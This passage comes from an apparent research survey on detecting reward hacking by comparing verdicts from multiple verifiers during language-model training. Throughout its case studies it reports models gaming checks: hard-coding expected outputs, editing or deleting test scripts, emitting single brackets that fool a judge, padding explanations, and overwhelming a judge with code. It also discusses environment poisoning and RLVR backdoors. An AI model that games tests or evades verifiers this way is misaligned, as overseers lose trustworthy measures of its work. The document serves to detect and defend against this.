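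When a state check rejects a rollout that the judge accepts, the cause may be a faulty environment or a policy that has learned to fool the judge, and a reviewer has to look at the tool calls to tell which. A faulty environment can produce many harmless disagreements. *Agent World Model* found that checks written purely in code sometimes reject successful rollouts because the simulated environment is imperfect. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a training run in which the policy learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept failed attempts.

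Unanimous verdicts don't trigger an alarm. A monitor can still review a small random sample of them, which is the only way this procedure could catch tampering that fools every verifier.

### Why direction matters

A two-way disagreement rate counts every rollout on which two verifiers differ. A *directed disagreement rate* counts only the rollouts that one specified verifier accepts and the other rejects. To detect reward hacking, the useful direction is usually "training verifier accepts, reference verifier rejects", because the policy gets no reward for a rollout that the training verifier rejects.

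Ray measured this rate before any training, by *fuzzing* the verifiers, which means feeding them many automatically generated inputs designed to expose mistakes. He wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic, tool calls and short programs, paired each with a stricter version, and ran both on the same cases. These are the rates at which the faulty verifier accepted a response and the strict one rejected it:

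| Task | Share of wrong responses in the test set | Faulty accepts, strict rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60% | 49.8% |
| Tool calls | 100% | 86.9% |
| Short programs | 100% | 55.7% |

The arithmetic rate is lower partly because 40% of the responses were correct. Among the wrong ones, the faulty arithmetic verifier accepted 83.2%. Ray built both the bugs and the test cases, so these figures don't predict the rates in a real training run. The method is still useful for finding verifier mistakes before a policy exploits them. For example, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the arithmetic verifier's false positives from 100 to 28 of 120 wrong responses.

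Ray then kept the responses that the faulty verifiers accepted and the strict ones rejected, and generated variations of them. After one round, the rate was 100% for all three tasks. Training can concentrate a policy's responses on a verifier's mistakes in a similar way, because it reinforces whatever earns reward.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether verifier errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. They trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A program could work out exactly which facts determined each decision, so it served as an exact verifier of the explanations. The researchers trained the models with several flawed verifiers and used the exact one to score the same rollouts without affecting the reward.

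One flawed verifier checked whether the cited facts were enough to justify the decision, but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. On held-out tasks, the flawed verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

The size of a disagreement was a poor guide to the damage. A verifier that used outdated rules scored the policy 0.31 and 0.38 too low at the end of its two runs, but the policy's true score rose to 0.875 and 0.840, close to the average of 0.871 with the exact reward. Another verifier, which checked only whether the decision was right and ignored the explanation, scored the policy only 0.23 too high, but the true score ended at 0.714, slightly below where it started.

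Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that, for the same amount of error in ranking explanations, verifiers that score too high do 2.3 times as much damage as those that score too low. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Scoring too low can also do harm. Random errors that hid or invented 15% of the citations lowered the verifier's scores and left the policy worse than it started. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of school mathematics in which random false negatives did more damage than random false positives.

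### How honest errors bury 50 tampered rollouts

An invented example shows how much the direction of disagreement can help when tampering is rare. A policy produces 10,000 rollouts, of which 4,000 are correct. Another 50 are wrong but pass the rule-based checker by using a trick. The remaining 5,950 are wrong but involve no trick.

The checker has a recall of 0.86, so it accepts 86% of correct rollouts. It accepts all 50 tampered rollouts and, for simplicity, no honestly wrong ones. The judge accepts 95% of correct rollouts, 5% of honestly wrong ones and 20% of tampered ones. If the two verifiers' errors are unrelated, the expected counts are:

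| Kind of rollout | Both accept | Checker accepts, judge rejects | Checker rejects, judge accepts | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,268 | 172 | 532 | 28 |
| Honestly wrong | 0 | 0 | 298 | 5,652 |
| Tampered | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3,278 | 212 | 830 | 5,680 |

The verifiers disagree on 1,042 rollouts, of which 40 (3.8%) are tampered. Among the 212 that the checker accepts and the judge rejects, 19% are tampered. A reviewer who read 30 rollouts chosen at random from all 1,042 would have about a 30% chance of seeing no tampered ones. If the 30 were chosen at random from the 212, that chance would be about one in a thousand.

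A third verifier can narrow the search further. If it has the same error rates as the judge and its errors are independent, it would reject about 9 of the 172 correct rollouts that the judge wrongly rejected, and 32 of the 40 tampered rollouts that the judge rejected. Tampering would then account for 79% of the rollouts that the checker accepts and both other verifiers reject, but 18 of the 50 tampered rollouts would fall outside this group.

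The improvement depends heavily on the verifiers making independent errors, which panels of language-model judges often don't. If the third verifier repeats half of the judge's wrong rejections, it rejects 86 correct rollouts along with the 32 tampered ones, so tampering accounts for only 27% of these rejections.

Now suppose the judge sets the reward instead, and it accepts all 50 tampered rollouts while the checker rejects them. These 50 join the 830 rollouts already in the pattern "checker rejects, judge accepts" and make up 5.7% of the new total of 880. Most of the others are correct rollouts that the checker wrongly rejected, and these false negatives make the tampering hard to detect.

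If better normalisation raises the checker's recall to 0.98, the number of correct rollouts in this group falls from 532 to 76, and the share of tampering rises to 11.8%. Most of the group is then honestly wrong rollouts that the judge accepted. If the judge also accepted only 1% of honestly wrong rollouts instead of 5%, the share of tampering would reach 27%.

When tampering fools the checker, the judge needs to improve. If the judge accepted 99% of correct rollouts instead of 95%, the share of tampering among "checker accepts, judge rejects" cases would rise from 19% to 54%. Raising the checker's recall to 0.98 instead would lower the share slightly, to 17%, because the checker would accept more correct rollouts and the judge would wrongly reject 5% of those too. A developer should therefore decide which direction of disagreement to monitor before deciding which verifier to fix.

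### Comparing the rate with a clean baseline

The number of disagreements can rise without tampering if the policy improves. If 6,000 of the 10,000 rollouts were correct and none were tampered, the checker would accept 5,160 and the judge would wrongly reject 258 of those, more than the 212 disagreements in the tampered example. The share of the checker's accepted rollouts that the judge rejects is a better measure, because it is 5.0% without tampering, however good the policy is, and 6.1% in the tampered example.

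A difference of one percentage point may be hard to distinguish from chance, because rollouts for the same prompt tend to produce the same errors. If errors were independent, the judge would reject about 175 of 3,490 accepted rollouts on average, with a standard deviation of 13, so 212 rejections would stand out. With eight rollouts per prompt and judge errors as strongly correlated as the checker errors that Xin measured, the standard deviation would be about 28, and 212 could easily be chance. The comparison should therefore treat each prompt, rather than each rollout, as a separate observation.

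*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used a simple alarm of this kind in training runs where a judge set the reward and a rule-based checker was the reference. The researchers watched for 14 known patterns of empty or misleading responses, such as a lone bracket. Every 10 training steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. For each pattern, they recorded the share of the 200 responses that fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge but rejected by the checker. They counted a pattern as exploited if its share was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive tests. Measuring the increase excluded mistakes the judge was already making at the start.

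The five-point threshold suits an exploit that is spreading quickly, but it would miss the 50 tampered rollouts in the example above, which are only 0.5% of the total. By the time the alarm went off in Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the judge had rewarded the pattern between 234 and 804 times. Lyu and colleagues didn't measure how often the alarm was wrong, because they used the same rule to define exploitation. They had also planted the patterns in the policy's earlier training, since the policy rarely produced them on its own.

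They also found that they could predict which pattern to watch most closely by multiplying how often the starting policy produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. This product is the rate at which the pattern would earn reward. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest product was the first to trigger the alarm. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right pattern in only six of them. A flaw that the judge almost always misses may therefore be less urgent than one it misses less often but that the policy already triggers regularly.

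The baseline should use tasks of similar difficulty. All the exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs happened on hard problems, where a cheating response was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. Averaging the rate over easy and hard problems would have made the increase look smaller.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why a change in the disagreement rate can be more informative than its level. With a weak training judge on medical tasks, a panel of stronger judges rejected about 39% of the newly credited criteria near the start of training, so an alarm set at 30% would have gone off immediately. Only the later rise showed that exploitation was growing, and that rise was similar for policies of three different sizes. With a stronger training judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

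A baseline from the start of training can't reveal an environment that was already poisoned. If someone falsified an answer key beforehand, the resulting disagreements are part of the baseline. A developer can find them by comparing tasks, for example by looking for one whose answers a judge rejects far more often than in similar tasks. A rate can also change for innocent reasons. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to put their answers in a box because the checker required it. This would reduce the rate of "checker rejects, judge accepts" without any change in mathematical ability.

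### The blind spot of the cascade

Many training systems already use both a checker and a judge, but in a way that prevents them from detecting tampering with the checker. The usual arrangement is a *cascade*. The checker runs first, and the judge sees only the rollouts that the checker didn't accept. *SearchArt* (2026), a method for training search agents, uses this rule:

reward = 1 if the checker accepts; otherwise, the judge's score from 0 to 1

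Huang and colleagues used a similar cascade for mathematics, in which the judge recovered some correct answers that the checker had rejected. By reducing these false negatives, the cascade raised the policy's average benchmark score by 2.3 points over a checker alone.

But a rollout that the checker accepts never gets a second verdict, so the pattern "checker accepts, judge rejects" can't appear in the logs, however often the policy fools the checker. In the invented example, a cascade that treats the judge's verdict as a score of 0 or 1 would reward all 50 tampered rollouts. It would record 830 disagreements, none of which involve tampering.

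The cascade also rewards a wrong rollout if either verifier accepts it, so it adds the judge's false positives to the checker's. In the example, it would reward 532 more correct rollouts than the checker alone, but also 298 more wrong ones.

Sending a random sample of accepted rollouts to the judge restores the missing information. With a 10% sample, the judge would check about 349 of the 3,490 accepted rollouts in the example. It would reject about 21 of them, including 4 that were tampered with. The cascade already sends 6,510 rollouts to the judge, so this would add about 5% to the judge's work. A larger sample would expose a rare exploit sooner. The sampled verdicts don't have to affect the reward.

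### Scoring how strongly verifiers disagree

With more than two verifiers, a monitor can rank rollouts by how strongly the verdicts conflict. *Vote entropy* measures how evenly the votes split. If p is the share of verifiers that accept a rollout, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Vote entropy is 1 for an even split and 0.72 for a vote of four to one. With only two verifiers, it is 1 for every disagreement and 0 for every agreement, so it gives no more information than a count of disagreements.

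*Dawid-Skene posterior entropy* accounts for each verifier's reliability. It applies the same formula to the probability that a rollout is correct, as estimated by Dawid and Skene's method, so disagreeing with a reliable verifier counts differently from disagreeing with an unreliable one.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* tested how well these scores identify mistakes by panels of 5 to 17 language-model judges. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong majority verdict gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect one. The study also introduced SCUR, a score based on the probability that each judge model assigns to each possible verdict and, where possible, how much those probabilities change when the question is presented differently.

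| Benchmark | Vote entropy | Dawid-Skene entropy | SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena (human preferences) | 0.625 | 0.673 | 0.696 |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.732 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.794 |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 0.585 | 0.640 | 0.654 |
| LLMEval² (response preferences) | 0.523 | 0.546 | 0.632 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Both disagreement scores were only slightly better than chance. Across the benchmarks, the majority was wrong on an average of 27% of items. In the half with the lowest vote entropy, it was wrong on about 20%, compared with 18% for Dawid-Skene entropy and 15% for SCUR. These benchmarks didn't include tampering or verifiers other than language models, so the scores could do better or worse in a real cross-check.

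Entropy also ignores the direction of disagreement, which can put the wrong rollouts at the top of a review list. In the first version of the invented example, 81% of the rollouts that the checker accepts and the judge rejects are correct, compared with 64% of those that the judge accepts and the checker rejects. If the Dawid-Skene method estimated these percentages perfectly, the entropies would be 0.70 and 0.94. A reviewer who started with the highest scores would read all 830 rollouts in the second group, none of them tampered, before reaching the 40 tampered ones in the first. The monitor should separate the two directions first and use entropy only to rank rollouts within each.

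When every judge votes the same way, neither disagreement score can separate right from wrong verdicts. SCUR still reached an average AUROC of 0.69 on such items. In one Chatbot-Arena item, all the judges chose the response that people had not preferred. Vote entropy was therefore zero, but SCUR gave the item a high risk score because the judges' preferences were unusually sensitive to the order of the two responses.

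## Has disagreement between verifiers exposed cheating in experiments?

In several experiments, a second verifier has exposed cheating that the first one rewarded. Some researchers gave already trained models coding tasks that were easy to cheat on and compared ways of detecting the cheating. Others trained a policy with rewards from a flawed verifier and scored its responses with a better one. In both kinds of experiment, verifiers also disagreed for reasons unrelated to cheating.

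### Three detectors on the same coding attempts

*EvilGenie* comes closest to the full scheme. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld ran three detectors on the same coding attempts and had people review the flagged cases. The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5), Anthropic's Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, the test cases and the script that runs them. It could edit all four files, so it could copy expected outputs into its program or change the tests.

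The first detector was a set of hidden tests, made by holding back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. The second flagged any change to the test files. The third was a language-model judge that read the problem and the final program, then decided whether the program cheated rather than whether it was correct.

The researchers counted hard-coded answers and altered tests as reward hacking. They classed *heuristic solutions* as a separate kind of misbehaviour. These are programs that get many inputs right without solving the general problem, for example by returning 0 for every large input.

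On nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The researchers called these problems ambiguous and analysed them separately. The three agents made 435 attempts at the other 145 problems:

| Final label | Passed all tests | Passed visible tests, failed a hidden one | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 | 3 | 25 |
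| Deleted the test script | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward hacking | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The middle column shows the nine attempts on which visible and hidden tests disagreed, five of which involved misbehaviour. Including the ambiguous problems brings the total to 14 disagreements: seven cases of reward hacking, three heuristic solutions and four honest attempts. Three of the honest attempts were too slow and one missed an edge case, and each failed only one hidden test. Disagreement was a much better sign of cheating here than in Zhang's experiment with short Python exercises, where similar disagreements showed no signs of deliberate hacking.

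The hidden tests still missed a lot. Two of Claude's three hard-coding attempts on the unambiguous problems failed even the visible tests, because it had copied only some of the answers. These attempts would earn no reward in training, but a study of only passing solutions would miss them. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed all the visible and hidden tests. The hidden tests were a random sample of the original tests, so they tended to have the same gaps.

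Most of the changes to test files were harmless. Gemini deleted the test script in five or six attempts (the paper gives both figures), always after writing a correct solution. The researchers think it had learned to tidy up its own test files. In one other attempt, Gemini removed the script's time limit. The researchers counted this as reward hacking, although the program was correct and passed the original script.

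The judges did better. The researchers compared seven models as judges on the 308 attempts by Codex and Claude, and these are the results for six of them:

| Judge | False alarms, unambiguous | Missed, unambiguous | False alarms, ambiguous | Missed, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
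| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The paper reports 12 true cases of reward hacking, although its tables add up to 11. Only four of them were on unambiguous problems. The hidden tests caught two of the four and raised three false alarms, while GPT-4.1 caught all four and raised none. The researchers therefore concluded that hidden tests added little to a good judge.

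There are too few cases to tell which of the better judges is best. The labels may also make the judges look more accurate than they are. People reviewed 27 problems, mostly ones that a detector had flagged, and the researchers assumed that the attempts GPT-5 judged legitimate involved no cheating. If every detector missed a case of cheating, that miss would count as a correct verdict for all of them.

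### Judges with longer records to read

A judge can read all of a short contest program, but judges have done worse on longer tasks. *EvilGenie* compares its results with those of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, which found reward hacking in 18 of 789 attempts by GPT-5 at more complex tasks. METR's judge missed 16.7% of cases, the same share as GPT-5 missed as a judge in *EvilGenie*, but it wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest attempts, compared with 1%. At those rates, it would flag 15 of the 18 real cases and about 35 honest attempts, so only 30% of its flags would be correct.

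*BenchShield* (2026), a study of how to protect the systems that grade agents, reports a much worse result. A model read the task description, the agent's record of its actions and the outcome, then decided whether the agent had cheated. It was right 36.4% of the time on 40 attempts, worse than a coin toss. It missed 65% of the cases of cheating and flagged 62.5% of the honest attempts. The record showed what the agent had tried, but the model also needed to see the grader's code and how the grader reached its result to know whether those actions could have affected the score.

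*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, gave its judges more evidence. They saw which files the agent had read and written, its calls to the evaluator, and scores that the researchers had recomputed. Averaged over two judges, the rate of reward hacking was 57.1%, ranging from 20.8% to 76.1% across seven agents. These figures measure how often the judges found cheating, not how accurate the judges were.

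A judge's accuracy may not carry over to new material either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of agents that improve themselves using a judge's scores, researchers adjusted a judge until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, agreement fell to 51.9%.

The same study caught one form of cheating by accident. One of its test cases was faulty, so no honest agent could pass it, but in some runs the agent passed by finding the answer key and copying the expected text. ImpossibleBench, another benchmark, does this deliberately, changing tests so that they contradict the task. An impossible test produces very few false alarms, but it only catches an agent that cheats on that test. *EvilGenie* adds that some of the behaviour ImpossibleBench counts as cheating is correcting a wrong test, which a user might welcome.

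### A mathematics judge that accepted a single bracket

All of these studies tested finished models. Huang and colleagues instead compared verifiers while a 7-billion-parameter policy was being trained on mathematics. Their training verifier was a cascade of Math-Verify and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that they had fine-tuned for the task. At each checkpoint, they had the policy answer 1,000 training problems and compared the training verifier's average reward with GPT-4o's.

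The two averages stayed close for about 450 iterations. The training reward then jumped, but GPT-4o's score didn't, and it fell steeply near the end of training. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening bracket, or with a long stretch of gibberish, and the small judge accepted both. The policy's accuracy on separate mathematics benchmarks also fell, which supports GPT-4o's lower scores.

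The same thing happened on two other training sets:

| Training set | When the rewards diverged | Benchmark score, checker alone | Benchmark score, fine-tuned judge added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | about iteration 450 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | about step 400 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | about step 200 | 41.4 | 35.9 |

The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show the full collapse.

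The comparison also gave no false alarms. The rewards didn't diverge when the researchers used Math-Verify alone, or the same small judge without fine-tuning. With a discriminative judge, the gap between the rewards never exceeded 0.004.

GPT-4o wasn't fully independent of the judge it exposed, because Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned the judge on examples that agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier, the judge had also learned from the reference model, but a policy trained against that judge fooled both models. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4o had the correct answer to compare with, and a lone bracket clearly doesn't match it. Liu and colleagues' essay-like tasks had no correct answer.

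Comparing averages can miss a rare exploit. If the policy uses an exploit in 1% of its responses, the gap grows by only about 0.01, and the training verifier's false negatives can cancel that out. Huang and colleagues showed that the comparison can reveal an exploit once it has spread, but they didn't test whether counting individual disagreements by direction would have revealed it sooner.

### A panel that checked each new credit

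In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues did count individual disagreements, and in one direction only. They trained policies to answer medical and science questions, with a judge deciding which criteria on a rubric each response met. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training iterations, the policy answered 300 test prompts in its subject, and the researchers calculated

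exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)

The sums cover every criterion for every prompt, and w is the criterion's weight in the rubric. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the whole panel rejects only the first. The exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. If one panel member accepts that criterion, the rate is zero. This makes the measure conservative, provided the panel's unanimous rejections are correct.

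The rise from 39% to 65% mentioned earlier came from medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. On science questions, the rate with the same judge rose from 63% to 75%. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the rate showed no upward trend in either subject, and on science questions it stayed between 19% and 28%. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, were consistent with the panel's judgments. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

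Few of these exploits would look like cheating to a reader. The researchers used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36.0% of them, the response met only part of the criterion, such as half of a two-part requirement. In another 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the response had only implied or left out, and in the remaining 29.4%, it accepted something too vague or slightly different from what the criterion required. These proportions barely changed during training, even as the policy earned more credit from such leniency.

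A second comparison revealed flaws that the panel missed when it used the rubric. The researchers compared the original model's responses to those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

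About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things a response should contain, so the policy earned more by adding material. The training judge and the panel both applied this rubric, so their agreement couldn't reveal its flaw. The flaw became visible when the same three models judged responses without the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that works without a panel. They asked the policy to respond with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the same response would have been without it. As training went on, this gap shrank and then levelled off or widened again if the judge was weak. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which responses earned credit wrongly.

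The researchers trained only once per configuration, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. Because the panel consists of language models, it may share mistakes with the training judge.

### Two checkers for one logic puzzle

Two verifiers of the same kind can expose cheating if one tests something that the other ignores. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff and colleagues used puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains, each labelled as travelling east or west, and must find a rule that explains the labels. If train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, one possible rule is that trains with a red car go east. A model can cheat by stating only that train0 goes east and train1 goes west.

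The first checker tests whether the answer gives the right label for every train, so it accepts both the real rule and the list of labels. The second renames the trains and cars, keeps their colours and other properties, and tests the same answer. The real rule still works, but the list fails because there is no longer a train called train0.

A correct rule about the trains' properties still holds when the trains are renamed, so an answer that the first checker accepts and the second rejects must have relied on the names. Few disagreements in other experiments have such a clear explanation.

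The pair of checkers also caught lists disguised as rules. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an apparent rule whose condition was that the train contained one of several named cars. A judge might have mistaken it for a genuine rule.

Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 puzzles to each of 16 model configurations. GPT-5 used this kind of shortcut on 4 puzzles and GPT-5 nano on 368. With GPT-5 mini, the number rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium effort and 83 at high effort (the text of the paper gives 84). OLMo-3 32B never used a shortcut, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, used them 13 times. Models that the researchers believe had no RLVR training never used them.

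They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, each rewarded by a different checker. When the first checker set the reward, the two checkers' scores rose together until about step 250. After that, only the first checker's score kept rising, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the second checker set the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The runs differed only in the reward, so this is good evidence that the first, weaker checker caused the cheating.

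The method requires knowing a change that shouldn't affect a correct answer, and it only catches cheating that the change disrupts. For instance, a model could list the exact combination of colours and lengths of each eastbound train, and that list would pass both checkers even if it missed the general pattern.

### Disagreements that did no harm

Of these studies, only the one by Arunkumar and colleagues had an exact score for every rollout. Their access-rule experiment, described earlier, had only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could go through all of them.

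Before training, the researchers measured each flawed verifier's *selection error*. They took pairs of explanations with different true scores and calculated how often the verifier preferred the worse one, counting a tie as half an error. Random guessing gives 0.5. They then trained a policy with each verifier, starting from a true score of 0.731:

| Training verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
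|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Treats related facts as interchangeable | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of citations | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Ignores irrelevant citations, rewards relevant ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of citations | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Checks only that the cited facts are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
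| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs. The researchers measured the judge's selection error on requests from the training set and the other scores on a separate set of examples.

In this table, every verifier with a selection error below 0.1 improved the policy, and every verifier above 0.13 left it worse than it started. The average score was less informative. At the start of training, the language-model judge gave the policy's explanations an average score of 0.884, well above their true score of 0.731. A monitor that compared averages would have flagged the judge, but training with it worked nearly as well as training with the exact verifier.

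A bonus given to every rollout in a group cancels out, so it mattered only whether the judge ranked the rollouts correctly. A developer with two scoring verifiers could therefore check how often they rank a group's rollouts differently, as well as how far apart their average scores are.

With the verifier that rewarded relevant citations and ignored irrelevant ones, the policy's verifier score reached 0.974 while its true score fell to 0.692. The policy had learned to cite more facts, an average of 7.4, up from 6.1 at the start. The verifier that checked only the decision soon accepted every rollout, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

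The researchers repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings. In ten new runs, the verifier that checked only for sufficiency again scored policies too high, by 0.14 to 0.31. But training on it left the true score only 0.017 to 0.096 lower than training on the exact reward did, compared with 0.218 lower in the original experiment. They tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

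### What AI companies report

AI companies have published much less detail about cross-checking in their own training. One of the clearest accounts comes from Meta's *Gaia2*. Its verifier uses exact rules to check details such as which email an agent replied to, and a language-model judge to compare text that can be worded in different ways. On 450 attempts that people had labelled, this combination was right 98% of the time. A language model that applied all the criteria by itself was right 72% of the time and accepted too many failures.

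The training run mentioned earlier, in which a policy fooled the judge with complicated code, used an early version of this verifier. The exploit appeared on search tasks, where only the agent's final message to the user counts. The exact rules had almost nothing to check there, so the judge effectively decided the reward. In the published example, the agent had to name the contact who appeared most often in a calendar. Its message contained template code and no name, so a simple search for the expected name would have rejected it.

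The researchers fixed the problem by having the judge also check the message's style. They report that this prevented further reward hacking, but they don't say how often the exploit had worked or how they noticed it.

According to *EvilGenie*, Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) describe running both hidden tests and automatic classifiers on coding problems that are prone to reward hacking. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the hidden tests 5% of the time and triggered the classifier 14% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, both figures were 1%. If the two Sonnet 4 figures cover the same attempts, the model passed the hidden tests but triggered the classifier in at least 9% of them.

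It isn't clear which detector was right about those. The system cards don't say how accurate either method was, and *EvilGenie* says it is unclear whether the percentages cover all attempts or only those that passed the visible tests. The measured rate also depends on how cheating is defined. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts as reward hacking, but 25.3% when heuristic solutions were also counted.

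These figures come from evaluations of finished models, but companies also watch for cheating during training. A system card that Anthropic published in April 2026 has sections on monitoring behaviour during training and on reward-hacking evaluations. *EvilGenie* mentions that OpenAI found reward hacking in an early version of one of its reasoning models and discussed how well language-model judges detect it from the final code and from the model's written reasoning.

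### Deliberately poisoned environments

No published experiment appears to have tested whether disagreement between verifiers can expose secret poisoning of a training environment. Almost all the evidence concerns policies that exploited weaknesses in honestly built verifiers.

In some experiments, researchers plant the flaws themselves, so they know where the flaws are. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds chosen biases to a language-model judge, studies how a policy learns to exploit them, and presents an automatic detector that uses the training rollouts. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) runs a leaky evaluator and a strict one on the same programs and records which exploit each program uses. Both papers study what the policy does with the flaw, but an attacker would also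 try to hide the flaw from the reference verifier.

The attack in *Backdoors in RLVR* should not make correctness checks disagree, and it would be hard to detect in other ways too. It changes only prompts, needs about 200 poisoned examples regardless of the training set's size, and barely affects how well the model learns its tasks. A developer who looked for unusual rewards or falling accuracy would find little.

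Altered tests should be easier to catch, because they make wrong programs pass or correct ones fail. In a small, accidental example from *EvilGenie*, one ambiguous problem had an incorrect test case, and both of the cheating attempts that GPT-5 missed as a judge were on that problem. The judge hadn't seen the tests, so code written to satisfy the incorrect one could look like an honest mistake. A judge asked whether the program was correct might still have rejected it, and the disagreement with the tests would have pointed to the faulty test case.

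## What should happen to the reward when verifiers disagree?

When a checker and a judge give different verdicts on a rollout, the training algorithm still needs a reward for it. The developer can reward the rollout if either verifier accepts it, or only if both do. They can also drop the rollout from the update, penalise it, or keep the training verifier's reward and only log the disagreement. The choice depends mainly on how many of the disagreements are false alarms, and on whether the policy can learn to avoid causing disagreements.

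### Paying if either verifier accepts, or only if both do

Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 86% of correct rollouts and 0.5% of wrong ones, while a judge accepts 95% and 5%. If their errors are independent, the "either" rule rejects only the 0.7% of correct rollouts that both verifiers reject (0.14 × 0.05). The "both" rule accepts 81.7% of correct rollouts (0.86 × 0.95) and almost no wrong ones.

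| Rule | Correct rollouts accepted | Wrong rollouts accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 86.0% | 0.5% | 0.86 |
| Judge alone | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0.90 |
| Either | 99.3% | 5.5% | 0.94 |
| Both | 81.7% | 0.025% | 0.82 |

The "either" rule has the highest J and the "both" rule has the lowest. But if only 100 of 1,000 rollouts are correct, "either" rewards 99 correct rollouts and 49 wrong ones, so a third of the reward goes to wrong answers. "Both" rewards 82 correct rollouts and usually no wrong ones.

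J may also understate the harm from false positives. Gupta and Joshi report that when Rad and colleagues trained policies at a J of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 if most of the verifier's errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives. The score with a clean verifier was 20.8.

The "either" rule is also much easier to exploit, because it rewards any response that fools the checker or the judge. Under the "both" rule, a response has to fool both. If the judge catches 80% of the rollouts that exploit the checker, the exploit earns a reward under the "both" rule only 20% of the time instead of always.

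Whether 20% is low enough depends on the problem, because GRPO compares each reward with the group average. If a policy honestly solves a problem 40% of the time, its honest attempts earn about 0.33 on average under "both", so an exploit that earns 0.20 should become rarer. If it solves the problem only 10% of the time, honest attempts earn about 0.08, and the exploit can still spread.

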